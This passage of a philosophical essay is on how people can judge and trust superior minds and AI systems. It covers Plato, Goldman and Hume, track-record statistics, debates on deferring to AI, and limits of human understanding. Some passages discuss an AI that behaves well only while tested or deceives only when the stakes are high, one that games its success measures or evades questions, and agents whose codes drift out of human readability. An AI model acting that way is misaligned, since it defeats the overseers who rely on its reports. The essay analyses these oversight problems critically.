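Locke pitied people whose rulers kept them ignorant and told them what to believe. He compared them to patients who swallow a quack's pills without knowing what is in them. He thought the patients were better off, because they could refuse the pills or choose another physician. But to choose well, patients must be able to tell a good physician from a bad one, and Plato had raised doubts about whether they can.

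In Plato's *Charmides*, from the early fourth century BC, Socrates asks whether somebody who knew what knowledge is, but knew no medicine, could tell a real doctor from an impostor. He argues in three steps:

1. A doctor's knowledge is about health and disease, so to test whether someone has it, one must question him about health and disease.
2. One must then decide whether what he says is true and whether what he does is right.
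3. Only a person who knows medicine can decide that.

It follows that only a doctor can recognise a doctor. If the same argument holds for superior minds, only another superior mind could recognise one.

The third step is too strong. A patient who knows no medicine can tell whether his fever has gone, but not, from one case, whether the doctor cured him, because most fevers go away by themselves. But if townspeople keep count and find that one doctor's patients recover far more often than another's with the same complaint, they have learned something about the doctors without learning any medicine.

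The American philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that experts rely on one another much as patients rely on doctors. He described a paper in experimental physics with 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment alone, and each relied on measurements and calculations they could not check. So either nobody knows the result, or the team knows it though no member does, or a person can know something without having the evidence for it. Hardwig also concluded that refusing to think for oneself is sometimes rational, because laypeople who insist on judging a difficult subject themselves will hold worse beliefs than those who defer to experts.

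Locke would probably say that each physicist knows only the part he has worked through and has a well-founded opinion about his colleagues' results. The physicists could accept this without changing how they work. Hardwig's example is a stronger objection to the idea that relying on others is a second-best course for the ignorant, since these physicists are the world's experts on the question and still rely on one another.

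The physicists' case also differs from the bridge because other people with the same training could understand each physicist's work, so a suspicious colleague could have checked any part of it. The city's engineers may not be able to find anyone who can check the superior mind's work.

### A novice between two experts

Another American philosopher, Alvin Goldman (2001), took up Plato's problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* He imagined a novice who hears two experts disagree, knows too little to settle the question, and has to decide which to believe. He described five sources of evidence the novice might have.

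The novice can listen to the experts argue. She won't understand many of their premises, but she can notice whether one expert keeps answering the other's objections while the other has no reply. Goldman thinks this may be indirect evidence of who knows more. But it may only be evidence of who is quicker, and if both experts are superior minds, the novice might be unable to tell whether a reply is good or merely clever.

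The novice can also see which side other experts take. Goldman warns that the number who agree means little by itself. If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement adds nothing to his word. Suppose each expert is right about four yes-or-no questions in five, and the novice starts with no opinion. One expert's word makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of that expert's answer. If two more reach the same answer independently, the odds rise to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), but if they only copied the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Locke similarly says that an old story becomes no more credible when hundreds of people repeat a single witness. For the same reason, a hundred copies of one AI system that agree about a bridge should count as about one opinion.

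Experts can also vouch for one another through credentials, but someone must then judge whether the experts who award them are competent. Examiners who understood less than a superior mind could hardly give it a useful credential unless they tested only its results.

The novice can also look for an expert's interests and biases. If the expert who calls the bridge unsafe works for a firm that sells repairs, she should discount what he says. Goldman notes that comparing experts will not reveal a bias they all share. She has some idea of what human experts want, such as money or praise, but she may have no idea what an unfamiliar kind of mind wants.

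Finally, Goldman thinks the novice's best evidence may be an expert's track record. He argues that she can use it without already knowing the right answers, because a statement she cannot assess today may be obvious to her later. His example is a prediction, made in 2000, of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on a certain day in 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could not tell whether it was true, but anyone standing in the street in Santa Fe on that day will be able to. The novice can already check astronomers' record, because they have predicted many eclipses that have since happened.

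This seems to be a good answer to Socrates. It works particularly well for eclipses. Any one place sees a total eclipse only once in several centuries on average, so a single correct prediction of the day is strong evidence of skill. By contrast, an expert who correctly predicts that a sound-looking bridge will still be standing next year shows almost no skill.

### Three hundred judgements without an error

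Suppose the superior mind has made 300 judgements that people have since been able to check, and all were right. If it made mistakes in 1 per cent of cases, each independent of the others, the chance of getting all 300 right would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. Statisticians would therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that its error rate is below about 1 per cent. One mistake in the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6 per cent.

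The limit for a flawless record of length *n* is the error rate *p* that satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *n* is large, *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Judgements, all correct | Error rate is below about | Time needed at one settled judgement a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1 month |
| 300 | 1% | 10 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 82 years |

People can therefore show fairly quickly that a source is good, but they need far longer to show that it is good enough for decisions where one mistake would be a disaster.

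The limit can also mislead when the thing predicted is rare. If one bridge in a thousand fails in a given year, a source that knew nothing and called every bridge safe would have about a 74 per cent chance of judging 300 bridges without an error. A much better source might catch every failing bridge but wrongly condemn 1 per cent of the sound ones. Among a thousand bridges it would condemn the one that will fail and about ten that won't, so only about one warning in eleven would be right, although the source would be right about 99 per cent of bridges. (The formula for revelation gives the same answer, with *q* at 0.001 and *g* at 0.99.) The engineers should therefore count separately how often its past *warnings* proved right. Even a one-in-eleven chance of collapse would be a good reason to close the bridge for a day and inspect it.

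The difficulties are more serious when nobody ever settles the judgement. If the city believes the warning and replaces the bridge, it will never find out whether the old one would have fallen, though engineers can cut up the steel and look for cracks. The judgements people can settle tend to be short-term ones with clear answers, and a source may be excellent at those but poor at the rest. People may also settle a case wrongly. For several months the researchers in Edinburgh would have counted one of Milne's correct judgements as a mistake.

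The arithmetic also applies only if future cases are of the same kind as past ones. The engineers can infer little about how well the source will judge a concrete bridge in the Arctic from three hundred correct judgements about steel bridges in a mild climate. Yet people are most likely to need a superior mind's help with unusual cases. It is also hard for the checker to tell which cases are of the same kind, because two bridges that look alike to the engineers may differ in a way that affects how well the source can judge them.

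The calculation doesn't work for a source that behaves well only while someone is testing it. A garage that recognises the inspector's car can repair it perfectly and cheat everyone else, so 300 perfect inspections, or even 300,000, would be no evidence of how it treats other customers. The inspector does better to send cars that look like any other customer's, or to examine the cars of some of last week's real customers, picked at random. That would catch a garage that cheats often, but not one that is waiting for a single valuable car. If a source would lie in only one of 10,000 judgements, examining 300 of them at random has a 3 per cent chance of finding the lie. The engineers would need some other reason to believe that it is honest.

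### Deferring to AI systems

Philosophers have recently applied these arguments to AI systems, which already judge better than their users in some narrow tasks. They disagree about whether such a system can be an epistemic authority (a source much better placed than the user to reach the truth about some subject) and how far the user should defer to it.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that some AI systems could qualify as epistemic authorities. Following the philosopher Rico Hauswald, who also defends this idea, he cares about how reliably a source provides knowledge, not whether it has beliefs. Lange then considers preemptionism, a view philosophers first developed for human experts. It holds that a user who recognises an authority should replace their own reasons with its verdict rather than add the verdict to them. The usual argument is from the track record. If the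 source is right more often than you are, any compromise between its judgement and yours will make you wrong more often than adopting its judgement would.

Overruling a more accurate system can make a person wrong much more often. Suppose a system is right about 95 yes-or-no questions in 100 and a doctor is right about 70, with independent mistakes. On average, they will disagree on 32 questions in 100, and the system will be right on 28.5 of those. A doctor who always goes with the system will be right 95 per cent of the time. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right 82.5 per cent of the time.

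Even so, she should not ignore her own opinion. When she and the system agree, their answer is about 98 per cent likely to be right, but when they disagree, the system's answer is only about 89 per cent likely to be right. If a treatment is so dangerous that she would give it only when at least 90 per cent sure, she should withhold it when they disagree. If she ignored her own opinion, she would treat the system's answer as 95 per cent likely to be right every time, and would give the treatment even in those cases.

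Lange himself rejects preemptionism. He argues that a successful system can look infallible, so users assume it has already considered whatever they know. Users may also find its errors hard to notice because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt. And a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained verdict is left with no reasons. Many chatbots now write out some reasoning, which may help with this last problem, but *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links displaying such reasoning to users' readiness to see the system as superior and defer to it.

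Lange proposes that the user treat the system's output as one weighty reason among others. In practice, the user should defer unless:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees; or
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

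The last condition is particularly useful. If the engineers know that a contractor strengthened the bridge last spring and that the drawings do not show it, they should say so and ask for a new judgement, as Lange recommends. This condition may be hard to apply in general, since a layperson often cannot tell what a better mind has considered. The conditions also do not protect anyone from a source that deceives only when it matters, because such a source would leave no evidence of bias or recurring error beforehand. Lange thinks that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, and that narrow medical-imaging systems with rigorous clinical testing come closest.

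In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that an AI system cannot be an expert, however accurate it is, because expertise requires a relation to understanding that these systems lack and intellectual abilities that they do not show. According to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice about the paper, such a system can have at most a weak authority in certain contexts. Ferrario and his co-authors do accept that a person who successfully takes up an AI system can form a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. This account fits a radiologist who knows the strengths and weaknesses of her software. It is less clear that the account fits the engineers, who may understand so little of the superior mind's judgement that they contribute almost nothing to the pair.

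Others object that AI systems cannot answer for what they say. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that if large language models cannot take responsibility, they cannot be epistemic authorities. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, finds a related problem in the kind of teamwork that Hardwig described. Most philosophers who study such teamwork accept that scientists who cannot check one another's work need to trust one another, and that only agents who can be held to account can do so. Many fields now depend on opaque AI systems, and this view does not explain how scientists can properly rely on them.

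Accountability helps a checker because it gives the source a reason to be careful and honest. A physicist who invents data may lose her career. But people also rely on things they could never hold to account. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* gives the example of a calculator, which people sensibly use instead of doing their own arithmetic, and suggests that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task if its users understand well enough what it does and what it cannot do. People understand calculators this well because they can do any of the sums themselves, if slowly, and because calculators have no motive to lie. People would have neither reassurance about a superior mind whose workings nobody understands.

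Some of this dispute is about words. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and testimony, argues that philosophers, including Hauswald, who revise such concepts to fit AI systems do little to answer the important questions. The engineers have some reason to agree, because whether they call the superior mind an authority, an expert or an instrument, they still have to estimate how likely the bridge is to fall. To do that, they need to know how good the source is at cases like this one and whether it is telling the truth.

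People would not need to settle either point if they could check the mind's reasons. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes how, in May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. The same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and put it into terms their colleagues could use, so nobody had to take the company's word. Park worries more about systems that advise on subjects like logistics or finance and are right often enough to become indispensable, though nobody can examine their reasoning. He wants such systems to state the claims that matter most to a decision in a form that a computer can check. He grants that a valid proof can still start from false premises, so somebody would still have to check the premises, for example by inspecting a bridge to see whether it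 matches the drawings.

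## Do higher minds differ from ours in degree or in kind?

Locke gave his higher spirits some abilities that people have in smaller measure, such as memory, and others that people may lack altogether, such as new senses. Two minds differ only in degree if the lesser could come to understand everything the greater understands, given enough time, paper and teaching, and they differ in kind if the greater uses some concept that the lesser could never form. A beginner may need a month for a chess problem that a master solves in a minute, but he can follow the solution when the master shows it to him. No amount of teaching will get a dog to understand what a mortgage is. The engineers at the bridge would like to know whether they could learn to understand the greater mind, as the beginner can, or whether it uses concepts they could never form.

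### Leibniz's reply

The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered Locke almost section by section in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a dialogue he had largely written by 1704. Locke died that October, and according to the website Early Modern Texts, Leibniz left the book unpublished partly because he had hoped for a reply from him. It was published in 1765.

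The speaker Philalethes gives Locke's views, and Theophilus gives Leibniz's. In the modernised version on Early Modern Texts, Philalethes repeats Locke's guess that angels see immediately thousands of things that people cannot take in. Theophilus replies that only God's knowledge is entirely intuitive. Other spirits, he says, often see at a glance what people work out slowly, but infinitely many truths are hidden from them too, wholly or for a time. They have to reach these by inference and demonstration, and in many cases by conjecture. If Leibniz is right, a superior mind will be able to show the steps behind at least some of what it knows, and some of its judgements will be guesses.

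Philalethes objects that this view makes spirits into animals like ourselves, only more perfect, as if everything up there were "just like here". Theophilus accepts the description, saying that levels of perfection vary infinitely but the foundations are the same everywhere. He adds that every spirit has infinitely many others above it, and that people can at least be glad none of them visibly outdoes us on this planet.

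Leibniz's reasons are uneven. He says that spirits must meet difficulties because otherwise they would miss the pleasure of discovery, which hardly proves anything. He also relies on his maxim that unknown things resemble known ones, which he recommends partly because it makes philosophy easy. A better argument, which he does not give, comes from counting. In any fixed system of mathematics with finitely many symbols, only finitely many proofs have a billion symbols or fewer, but there are infinitely many theorems, so all but finitely many theorems need longer proofs. A spirit that could take in a billion symbols at a glance would still have to approach those theorems in stages, unless it knew them without going through a proof.

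Locke said that people often lack the ideas they need. Leibniz doubts that they lack the clear ideas used in reasoning. He thinks a colour or a taste is a blur of many tiny ideas, each distinct, that people do not notice separately. Other creatures have countless such blurs that humans lack, but these mostly guide those creatures' inclinations and observations, and provide little to reason with. On this view, a spirit with a sixth sense could not convey its sensation to the engineers, but it might still describe the fine structure in the steel that caused the sensation, and they could reason about that.

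Leibniz thinks the number of things to consider is often what stops people. His example is a heap of a thousand cannon-balls, which nobody can take in until someone arranges them in a pattern, as arsenals do. If the pattern is a pyramid with a square base, one ball at the top and *n* balls along each bottom edge, the total is *n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/6. Someone who knows the formula can count fourteen balls along one bottom edge and work out that the pile contains 1,015.

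Leibniz admitted that such short formulae are not always available. He complained that nobody had an easy and certain test for prime numbers, and that algebra could not solve equations above the fourth degree except in special cases. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a test for primes that always gives the right answer and whose running time grows only moderately with the number of digits. But Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no general formula using roots exists for equations of the fifth degree, which rules out the kind of solution Leibniz hoped for. In 1704, nobody could have known which of the two problems could be solved as he wanted.

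Leibniz also distinguishes truths that are strictly "above reason" from those that are only beyond present human abilities. A truth is above reason if created minds can learn it but none, however exalted, can understand *why* it is true. Predicting the year in which Vesuvius will erupt doesn't meet this definition, because we might be able to do it with better organs and more information. Nor does working out the details of an eclipse mentally in the time it takes to say the Lord's Prayer, which no astronomer could do but some spirits might find easy. For Leibniz, then, the great difference in kind is between God and all created minds, including angels.

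### Hume's doubt about checking

If higher spirits have to reason, they can presumably make mistakes, and so can anyone who checks them. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argues that checking our reasoning never quite removes our doubt about it. He says the rules of arithmetic are certain, but people can make mistakes when they apply them.

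His evidence comes from ordinary practice. No mathematician fully trusts a proof on the day he discovers it. His confidence grows each time he goes over it, grows more when his friends approve, and is complete only when the learned world agrees. Merchants do not rely on their accountant's skill alone either, but on the artificial structure of the accounts. Under double-entry bookkeeping, for instance, a clerk enters every sale twice, and if he miscopies one figure the two columns will not balance. (They balance perfectly well if he forgets the sale altogether.)

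Then Hume pushes the doubt further:

1. A person adds up a long account and believes the total.
2. He remembers that he has made mistakes in such sums, so he lowers his confidence.
3. His estimate of his own reliability comes from the same fallible mind, so he must lower his confidence again to allow for errors in the estimate.
4. That correction is also fallible, and so on without end.

Hume says that no finite quantity can survive an endless series of reductions, so in the end nothing remains of the original belief.

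*Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise* defends Hume's argument but reports that most commentators find it badly flawed, usually in its account of how the probability shrinks. One easily seen fault is in the arithmetic, because endless doubts need not reduce confidence to zero. If each doubt removes 1 per cent of the remaining confidence, a hundred doubts reduce it to 37 per cent, and further doubts take it towards zero. But if the first doubt removes 1 per cent, the second a hundredth of 1 per cent, the third a ten-thousandth of 1 per cent, and so on, confidence never falls below about 98.99 per cent.

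The other fault is that doubting an estimate need not lower it. Suppose the accountant thinks he gets 95 totals in 100 right, then reflects that the true figure might equally well be 92 or 98. The average is still 95. His estimate is less firm than he thought, which may be a good reason to collect more evidence, but it gives him no reason to trust the total less.

The paper's defence is that Hume was not attaching numbers to propositions. He thought of reasoning as a chain of ideas in the mind, and of probability partly as the force with which a belief strikes someone. This reading may be fairer, but it makes the argument less useful to a checker who wants to know how sure he should be. Hume used the regress to show that belief does not come from reason alone. He says everyone goes on believing things because, after the first doubt or two, the mind is straining and further doubts have less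 effect.

Hume's observation about mathematicians and merchants matters most here, and it does not depend on the regress. People make long reasoning trustworthy by adding checks from outside it, as when a mathematician's friends read his proof. If a superior mind is far enough ahead, there may be no scholars able to check its work, and a second superior mind with the same blind spots would be a poor substitute.

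### Kant's intuitive understanding

Immanuel Kant read the *New Essays* when it appeared, and according to Early Modern Texts, scholars consider this decisive for his development. As a young man, he had treated the difference between higher minds and ours as one of degree. In his *Universal Natural History* (1755), he guessed that the inhabitants of the outer planets think more nimbly than people because their bodies are made of finer matter, and he quoted Alexander Pope's lines about superior beings who show off Newton as people show off an ape.

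He draws a much sharper contrast later, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). There he argues that human knowledge combines the senses, which present particular things, with the understanding, which sorts them under general concepts. A general concept leaves out most of what is true of the things it covers. Someone who knows that a structure is a suspension bridge still has to look at it to find out how many of its rivets have rusted.

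In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant describes an understanding that, unlike ours, would grasp a whole and everything about its parts in a single act. It would not distinguish what is possible from what is actual. Kant thinks people need that distinction because they can think of things that their senses have not presented to them.

This goes well beyond Locke's angels, who see connections between ideas but still get the ideas from somewhere. Kant uses such an understanding to show what is peculiar to ours, without claiming that it exists. He suggests that only God could have a mind whose knowledge did not depend on receiving anything. A superior mind that has to study the drawings of the bridge is like ours in this respect, however fast it studies them.

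Kant left room for another difference, though. He held that people can perceive things only in space and time, and that we cannot tell whether other thinking beings perceive under the same conditions. A being that did not might have a science no human could picture. But people can sometimes use algebra to work out what they cannot picture. No one can visualise a four-dimensional cube, yet a schoolchild can count its corners, because each new dimension doubles the number, from 4 in a square to 8 in a cube and 16 in the four-dimensional figure.

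### The modern case for fixed limits

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines people who stay at the mental level of a nine-year-old. They can speak and they know a great deal about the world, but they will never understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism or Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like this, the equations would still be true, but nobody could conceive of them. Nagel thinks we are probably in a similar position with some other truths.

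He is answering philosophers who doubt that it makes sense to talk about truths no human could conceive. He imagines that one of the nine-year-olds takes up philosophy and suggests there may be truths that he and his friends could never conceive. His friends tell him he is talking nonsense, but we can see that he is right.

The example makes the possibility hard to deny, but it is less useful for judging how likely that possibility is, because it doesn't show that people have stopped at any such level. The nine-year-olds can also check more than one might expect, since they can tell whether a radio works even though they cannot follow Maxwell's equations.

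In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the British philosopher Colin McGinn tried to identify an actual limit on human understanding. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. A monkey may be able to grasp properties that a rat cannot, and he sees no reason why the series should end with us. He argues that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and that our minds are closed to it. Introspection shows us consciousness but not the brain, and perception shows us the brain only as a thing in space. When we infer hidden causes from what we perceive, he says, we introduce only more spatial concepts.

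The last step is the weakest, because physicists started from what they could see and touch and ended up with curved spacetime and quantum states, which are not much like anything anyone has seen or touched. Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), raised a different objection. A monkey cannot understand the answers to questions about electrons, but it is not baffled, because it cannot understand the questions either. People do understand the question of how brains produce consciousness, which is some reason to think they could understand the answer. But understanding a question does not guarantee that the answer will use concepts one has. Leibniz understood the question of how to solve fifth-degree equations, and the answer was not of the sort he was looking for.

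In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the linguist Noam Chomsky gives a more general argument. He divides what people do not know into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. A child can learn a language from rather little evidence because its mind is already disposed towards some grammars, which makes other possible grammars very hard to learn. Chomsky thinks that the capacity to form scientific theories works similarly. A mind with no built-in leanings would get nowhere, because endless theories would fit its evidence, but the leanings that help people find some theories also keep them from finding others.

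Chomsky's favourite illustration is a rat in a maze. A rat can learn quite complicated routes, but not one that requires it to turn right at every prime-numbered junction (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on), because it has no concept of a prime. In *The Mysteries of Nature: How Deeply Hidden?* (2009) he suggests that people met a similar limit with Newton's theory of gravity. Scientists had hoped to understand the world as a machine whose parts push one another, but gravity acted across empty space. They gave up on understanding the world itself and settled for theories they could understand.

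Biology makes it plausible that human minds have some limits, but Chomsky's argument does not show where they are. Writing and mathematics may let people get around innate tendencies in a way that rats cannot. For example, a linguist may be able to describe in writing a grammar that no child could learn by ear.

### Deutsch's case against

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that there are any mysteries in Chomsky's sense. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can. Part of his argument draws on Alan Turing's 1936 description of a single machine that could carry out the instructions of any other. With enough time and memory, one general-purpose computer can do whatever any other can. Deutsch holds that brains are physical objects and that such computers can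 simulate any physical object, so a computer can do anything a brain can. If a superior mind is faster than ours or has more memory, people can build machines that supply speed and memory.

He also argues that the idea of a region beyond explanation undermines itself. If inexplicable things outside the region we understand can affect what happens inside it, our explanations of what happens inside are not really explanations. He thinks powers of this sort arrive in a jump. Tally marks are impractical for large numbers, but once people had ten digits whose value depends on their place, they could write any whole number, and later improvements made arithmetic easier without adding new numbers. On his view, humans have made the corresponding jump in explanation, and Nagel's nine-year-olds either have not made it or merely lack memory.

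The computing part proves less than it appears to, because the power to carry out any computation does not bring understanding with it. Turing modelled his machine on a clerk who follows simple rules with pencil and paper and doesn't need to understand what they are for. Given enough paper, Nagel's nine-year-olds could carry out every step of a program that checks a proof of Gödel's theorem without knowing what the theorem says. John Searle made much the same point in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), with a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook but understands no Chinese. If people simulated Locke's angel on a large computer, the angel might understand gold perfectly while its programmers did not.

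Deutsch can reply that understanding is a process the brain carries out, and that people differ from the clerk because they invent and criticise explanations. He may well be right. But then the claim that human invention can reach *every* explanation no longer rests on Turing's work. It rests on the success of science so far and on how odd it would be for there to be a boundary to what humans can explain. Science would have looked successful up to now whether or not there was such a boundary further on.

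The state of quantum mechanics fits both views. Physicists can calculate with the theory to many decimal places, but after a century they still disagree about what it implies about the world. Someone who agrees with Chomsky will see a parallel with gravity. Deutsch thinks that physicists have had a good explanation since the 1950s, in which all the possible outcomes occur in parallel universes, and that most of them have been slow to accept it.

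### Explanations longer than a lifetime

Suppose Deutsch is right that people lack only time and memory. A reader who spends a minute on each step and works 1,750 hours a year gets through about 4.2 million steps in a forty-year career. At that rate, an explanation with a billion steps would take about 9,500 years, so no one could work through it in practice, even if they could understand it in principle.

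How useful such an explanation would be depends on whether it has a pattern. If its billion steps consist of the same fifty-step argument applied to twenty million cases, a reader can understand the argument in an hour and have a machine check the cases. If the steps vary more but still have some structure, the superior mind could write layers of summaries, with each line covering, for example, a hundred lines in the layer below. Ten lines at the top would then cover everything, and a reader could reach any particular step by reading about 400 more, but could never check every step.

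If the explanation has neither pattern nor structure, people would learn from it only *that* the bridge will fall, which a reliable source could have told them without the explanation. It would be like Leibniz's cannon-balls in a disordered heap. The superior mind might understand more, because it could keep the whole explanation in mind at once. In that case, a difference of degree in memory would in practice amount to a difference in kind. The summaries also help only if people can form the concepts used in them, so a long enough explanation raises McGinn's question again.

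Understanding can come in degrees, however. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round has some understanding of the orbit, and a physics student has more. In *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, Wei (2026) builds a formal logic with a level of understanding for every whole number, where ideal understanding means reaching all of them. The first level requires an explanation. The second, meant to represent everyday understanding, also requires an explanation of why the first explanation works. A child who knows from a firefighter that faulty wiring caused a fire, but has no idea how wiring can start one, does not reach the second level. The engineers might reach the first level or two even if the superior mind is at the fiftieth, and that could be enough to decide where to put a gauge. The logic takes the levels as given, though, so it doesn't show whether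 a human could get from one to the next.

### Do AI systems have concepts that people lack?

For three centuries, people argued over this question without a superior mind to examine. Researchers can now look inside AI systems, and in *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether large language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call such distinctions "xeno-representations".

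Researchers usually start with a human idea, such as refusal or deception, and search the model for matching activity. They often find it, so models look full of familiar ideas. But searching only for familiar ideas will not reveal any others.

Their mathematical argument is that a model could draw far more distinctions than language can briefly describe. A distinction inside a model sorts its possible internal states into two groups. If there were infinitely many states, there would be more ways of sorting them than there are finite descriptions, so some distinctions would have no description at all. A real computer has finitely many states, so every distinction can be described, but most of the descriptions must be long. For example, a system of ten on–off switches has 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible distinctions, a number with 309 digits. The number of 100-character strings that can be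 written with 26 letters and a space has only 144 digits, so nearly all the distinctions have no description that short.

This is correct but shows very little about models, as Pierucci and colleagues partly acknowledge. Most of those distinctions are arbitrary, and no model uses them. The same arithmetic applies to human brains. The argument also conflates having no short description with having no concept. Most people can recognise a friend's face but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out.

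To find out whether a model really uses something alien, they propose starting from the model. Researchers would look for a pattern of internal activity that recurs reliably, change it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes in a consistent way. They would ask what the pattern means only afterwards. If every interpretation fails or proves unstable while the pattern itself stays stable, the pattern becomes a candidate for something alien. This seems a sensible way to separate finding a pattern from interpreting it. So far it is only a plan, and the examples are hypothetical, such as a pattern that responds alike to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch in a computer program.

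The paper's closest thing to evidence comes from earlier experiments by others. Kottur and colleagues found that AI agents that had to cooperate could develop a code that worked almost perfectly but that people could barely interpret. Lee, Cho and Kiela started with agents that communicated in human language. When the agents were then rewarded only for succeeding at a task, their language drifted away from ordinary usage. These results show that a code can be useful without being readable, but not that it expresses anything people could not learn to think.

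The main gap in the case for alien concepts is that "no adequate human concept exists" can mean either that nobody has the concept yet or that nobody could ever acquire it. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and English speakers can learn them. Nobody had the concept of entropy in 1600, but many people understand it today. Chess grandmasters have learned some concepts that researchers extracted from a chess-playing program. A candidate that passed all the proposed tests would show a concept that people had not yet interpreted. Only a long record of good teachers failing to teach it would begin to suggest that people will never understand it. As of 2026, there is some evidence that machines have unfamiliar concepts, but this work offers none that they have concepts we could never learn.

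### Authority without reasons that people can follow

Institutions that oversee experts generally assume that the overseers could follow the experts' reasoning if they tried. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always made this assumption without stating it, and asks what happens if it fails for a superintelligent system with limited powers. His paper is purely conceptual.

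Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which people cannot see, from incomprehensible reasoning, which people could inspect in full and still not follow. Courts in Wisconsin used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether offenders would commit further crimes. Its reasoning was opaque to judges because the company treated it as a trade secret, but the program was a simple statistical model that anybody with the code could have understood. Better tools may remove opacity, but Rost thinks they would not help with incomprehensibility.

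He then considers whether people could rely on results instead, and finds two difficulties beyond those that affect any track record. A system that governs changes the world, so people may be unable to tell what would have happened without it. It may also understand the measures of success better than the people who chose them. It could then score well without achieving what the measures are supposed to track, and the overseers would need the system's own abilities to notice.

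Rost argues that when a system is far beyond its overseers, openness, answerability and sanctions all weaken at once, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge its work. A central bank that explains itself poorly, by contrast, may still have to answer to a legislature that can see whether inflation is on target and replace its governor, so one check makes up for another. Three checks that all rely on the same overseers, who don't understand the system, may be little better than one, just as experts who copy one another count as a single opinion.

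Rost considers the objection that he has guaranteed his conclusion by judging a superhuman system with standards designed for humans. He answers that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, so they are not designed to fail everything. That is a fair reply to the objection as he puts it. But he also defines the gap between overseer and system as "radical" when the overseer can no longer judge well enough to keep the checks working. Radical gaps therefore break the checks more or less by definition, and we still have to find out whether any actual gap is radical.

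Rost also assumes that a system would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways people can follow. It might lose its advantage at finding answers but could still justify them, since someone can find a proof by a method that would baffle its readers and then write it out in ordinary steps. Rost concedes that if the trouble turns out to be opacity, justification becomes a technical problem that people might solve. His most pessimistic conclusion about legitimacy therefore depends on the question that Leibniz and Locke disagreed about.

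### What a checker should do in either case

If superior minds differ from us only in degree, the engineers can reasonably insist on an explanation. They may have to divide it among many people, use computers for the repetitive parts and accept summaries whose details they check only in places. Where the superior mind is guessing, they can ask it to show only that its judgement is more probable than not, which would be enough to close a bridge. Leibniz points out that one can sometimes demonstrate which side is more probable on the given facts, and so which side it would be prudent to take, even when nobody can demonstrate the truth.

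If higher minds differ from ours in kind, their explanations will stop making sense to people at some point, however patient people are. People can still check what a judgement implies about things they do understand. Chomsky's rat will never learn what a prime number is, so it can't work out that it should turn right at every prime-numbered junction in a maze. But if someone puts a lamp at each of those junctions, the rat can follow the lamps, and it will know whether there is food at the end. Relying on the lamps is a problem only if the food comes years later, or if whoever places them wants the rat to end up somewhere else.

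Most real cases will probably be mixed, with a few unfamiliar concepts in a long but otherwise ordinary argument. The engineers could then follow the ordinary parts and test the unfamiliar concepts separately, much as they could use steel bars to test a sense for metal fatigue without having that sense themselves.

The engineers should still ask for an explanation first, because nobody can tell in advance which case they are in. A failed explanation doesn't settle it either. The superior mind may be a poor teacher or have no good reasons, or the engineers may need to learn more mathematics. A mind that wanted to avoid questions would also say "You could not understand", and that is among the hardest of its claims for a human to test.

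## Proofs too long for any person to follow

A superior mind's explanation might be complete and in terms the engineers know, yet too long for them to read in a lifetime. Mathematicians have faced a milder version of this problem since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. People had written the program and knew what it did at every stage, but nobody could repeat its work by hand.

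### The four-colour theorem

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point may share a colour. Francis Guthrie suggested the theorem in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later.

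Colouring maps one after another could never prove the theorem, because there are infinitely many maps. Appel and Haken followed a plan that goes back to Kempe:

1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. Four colours are then enough for every smaller map.
2. Call a cluster of neighbouring countries *reducible* if, whenever a map contains it, one can turn a four-colouring of some smaller map into a four-colouring of the whole. The map in step 1 cannot contain a reducible cluster, because four colours would then be enough for it.
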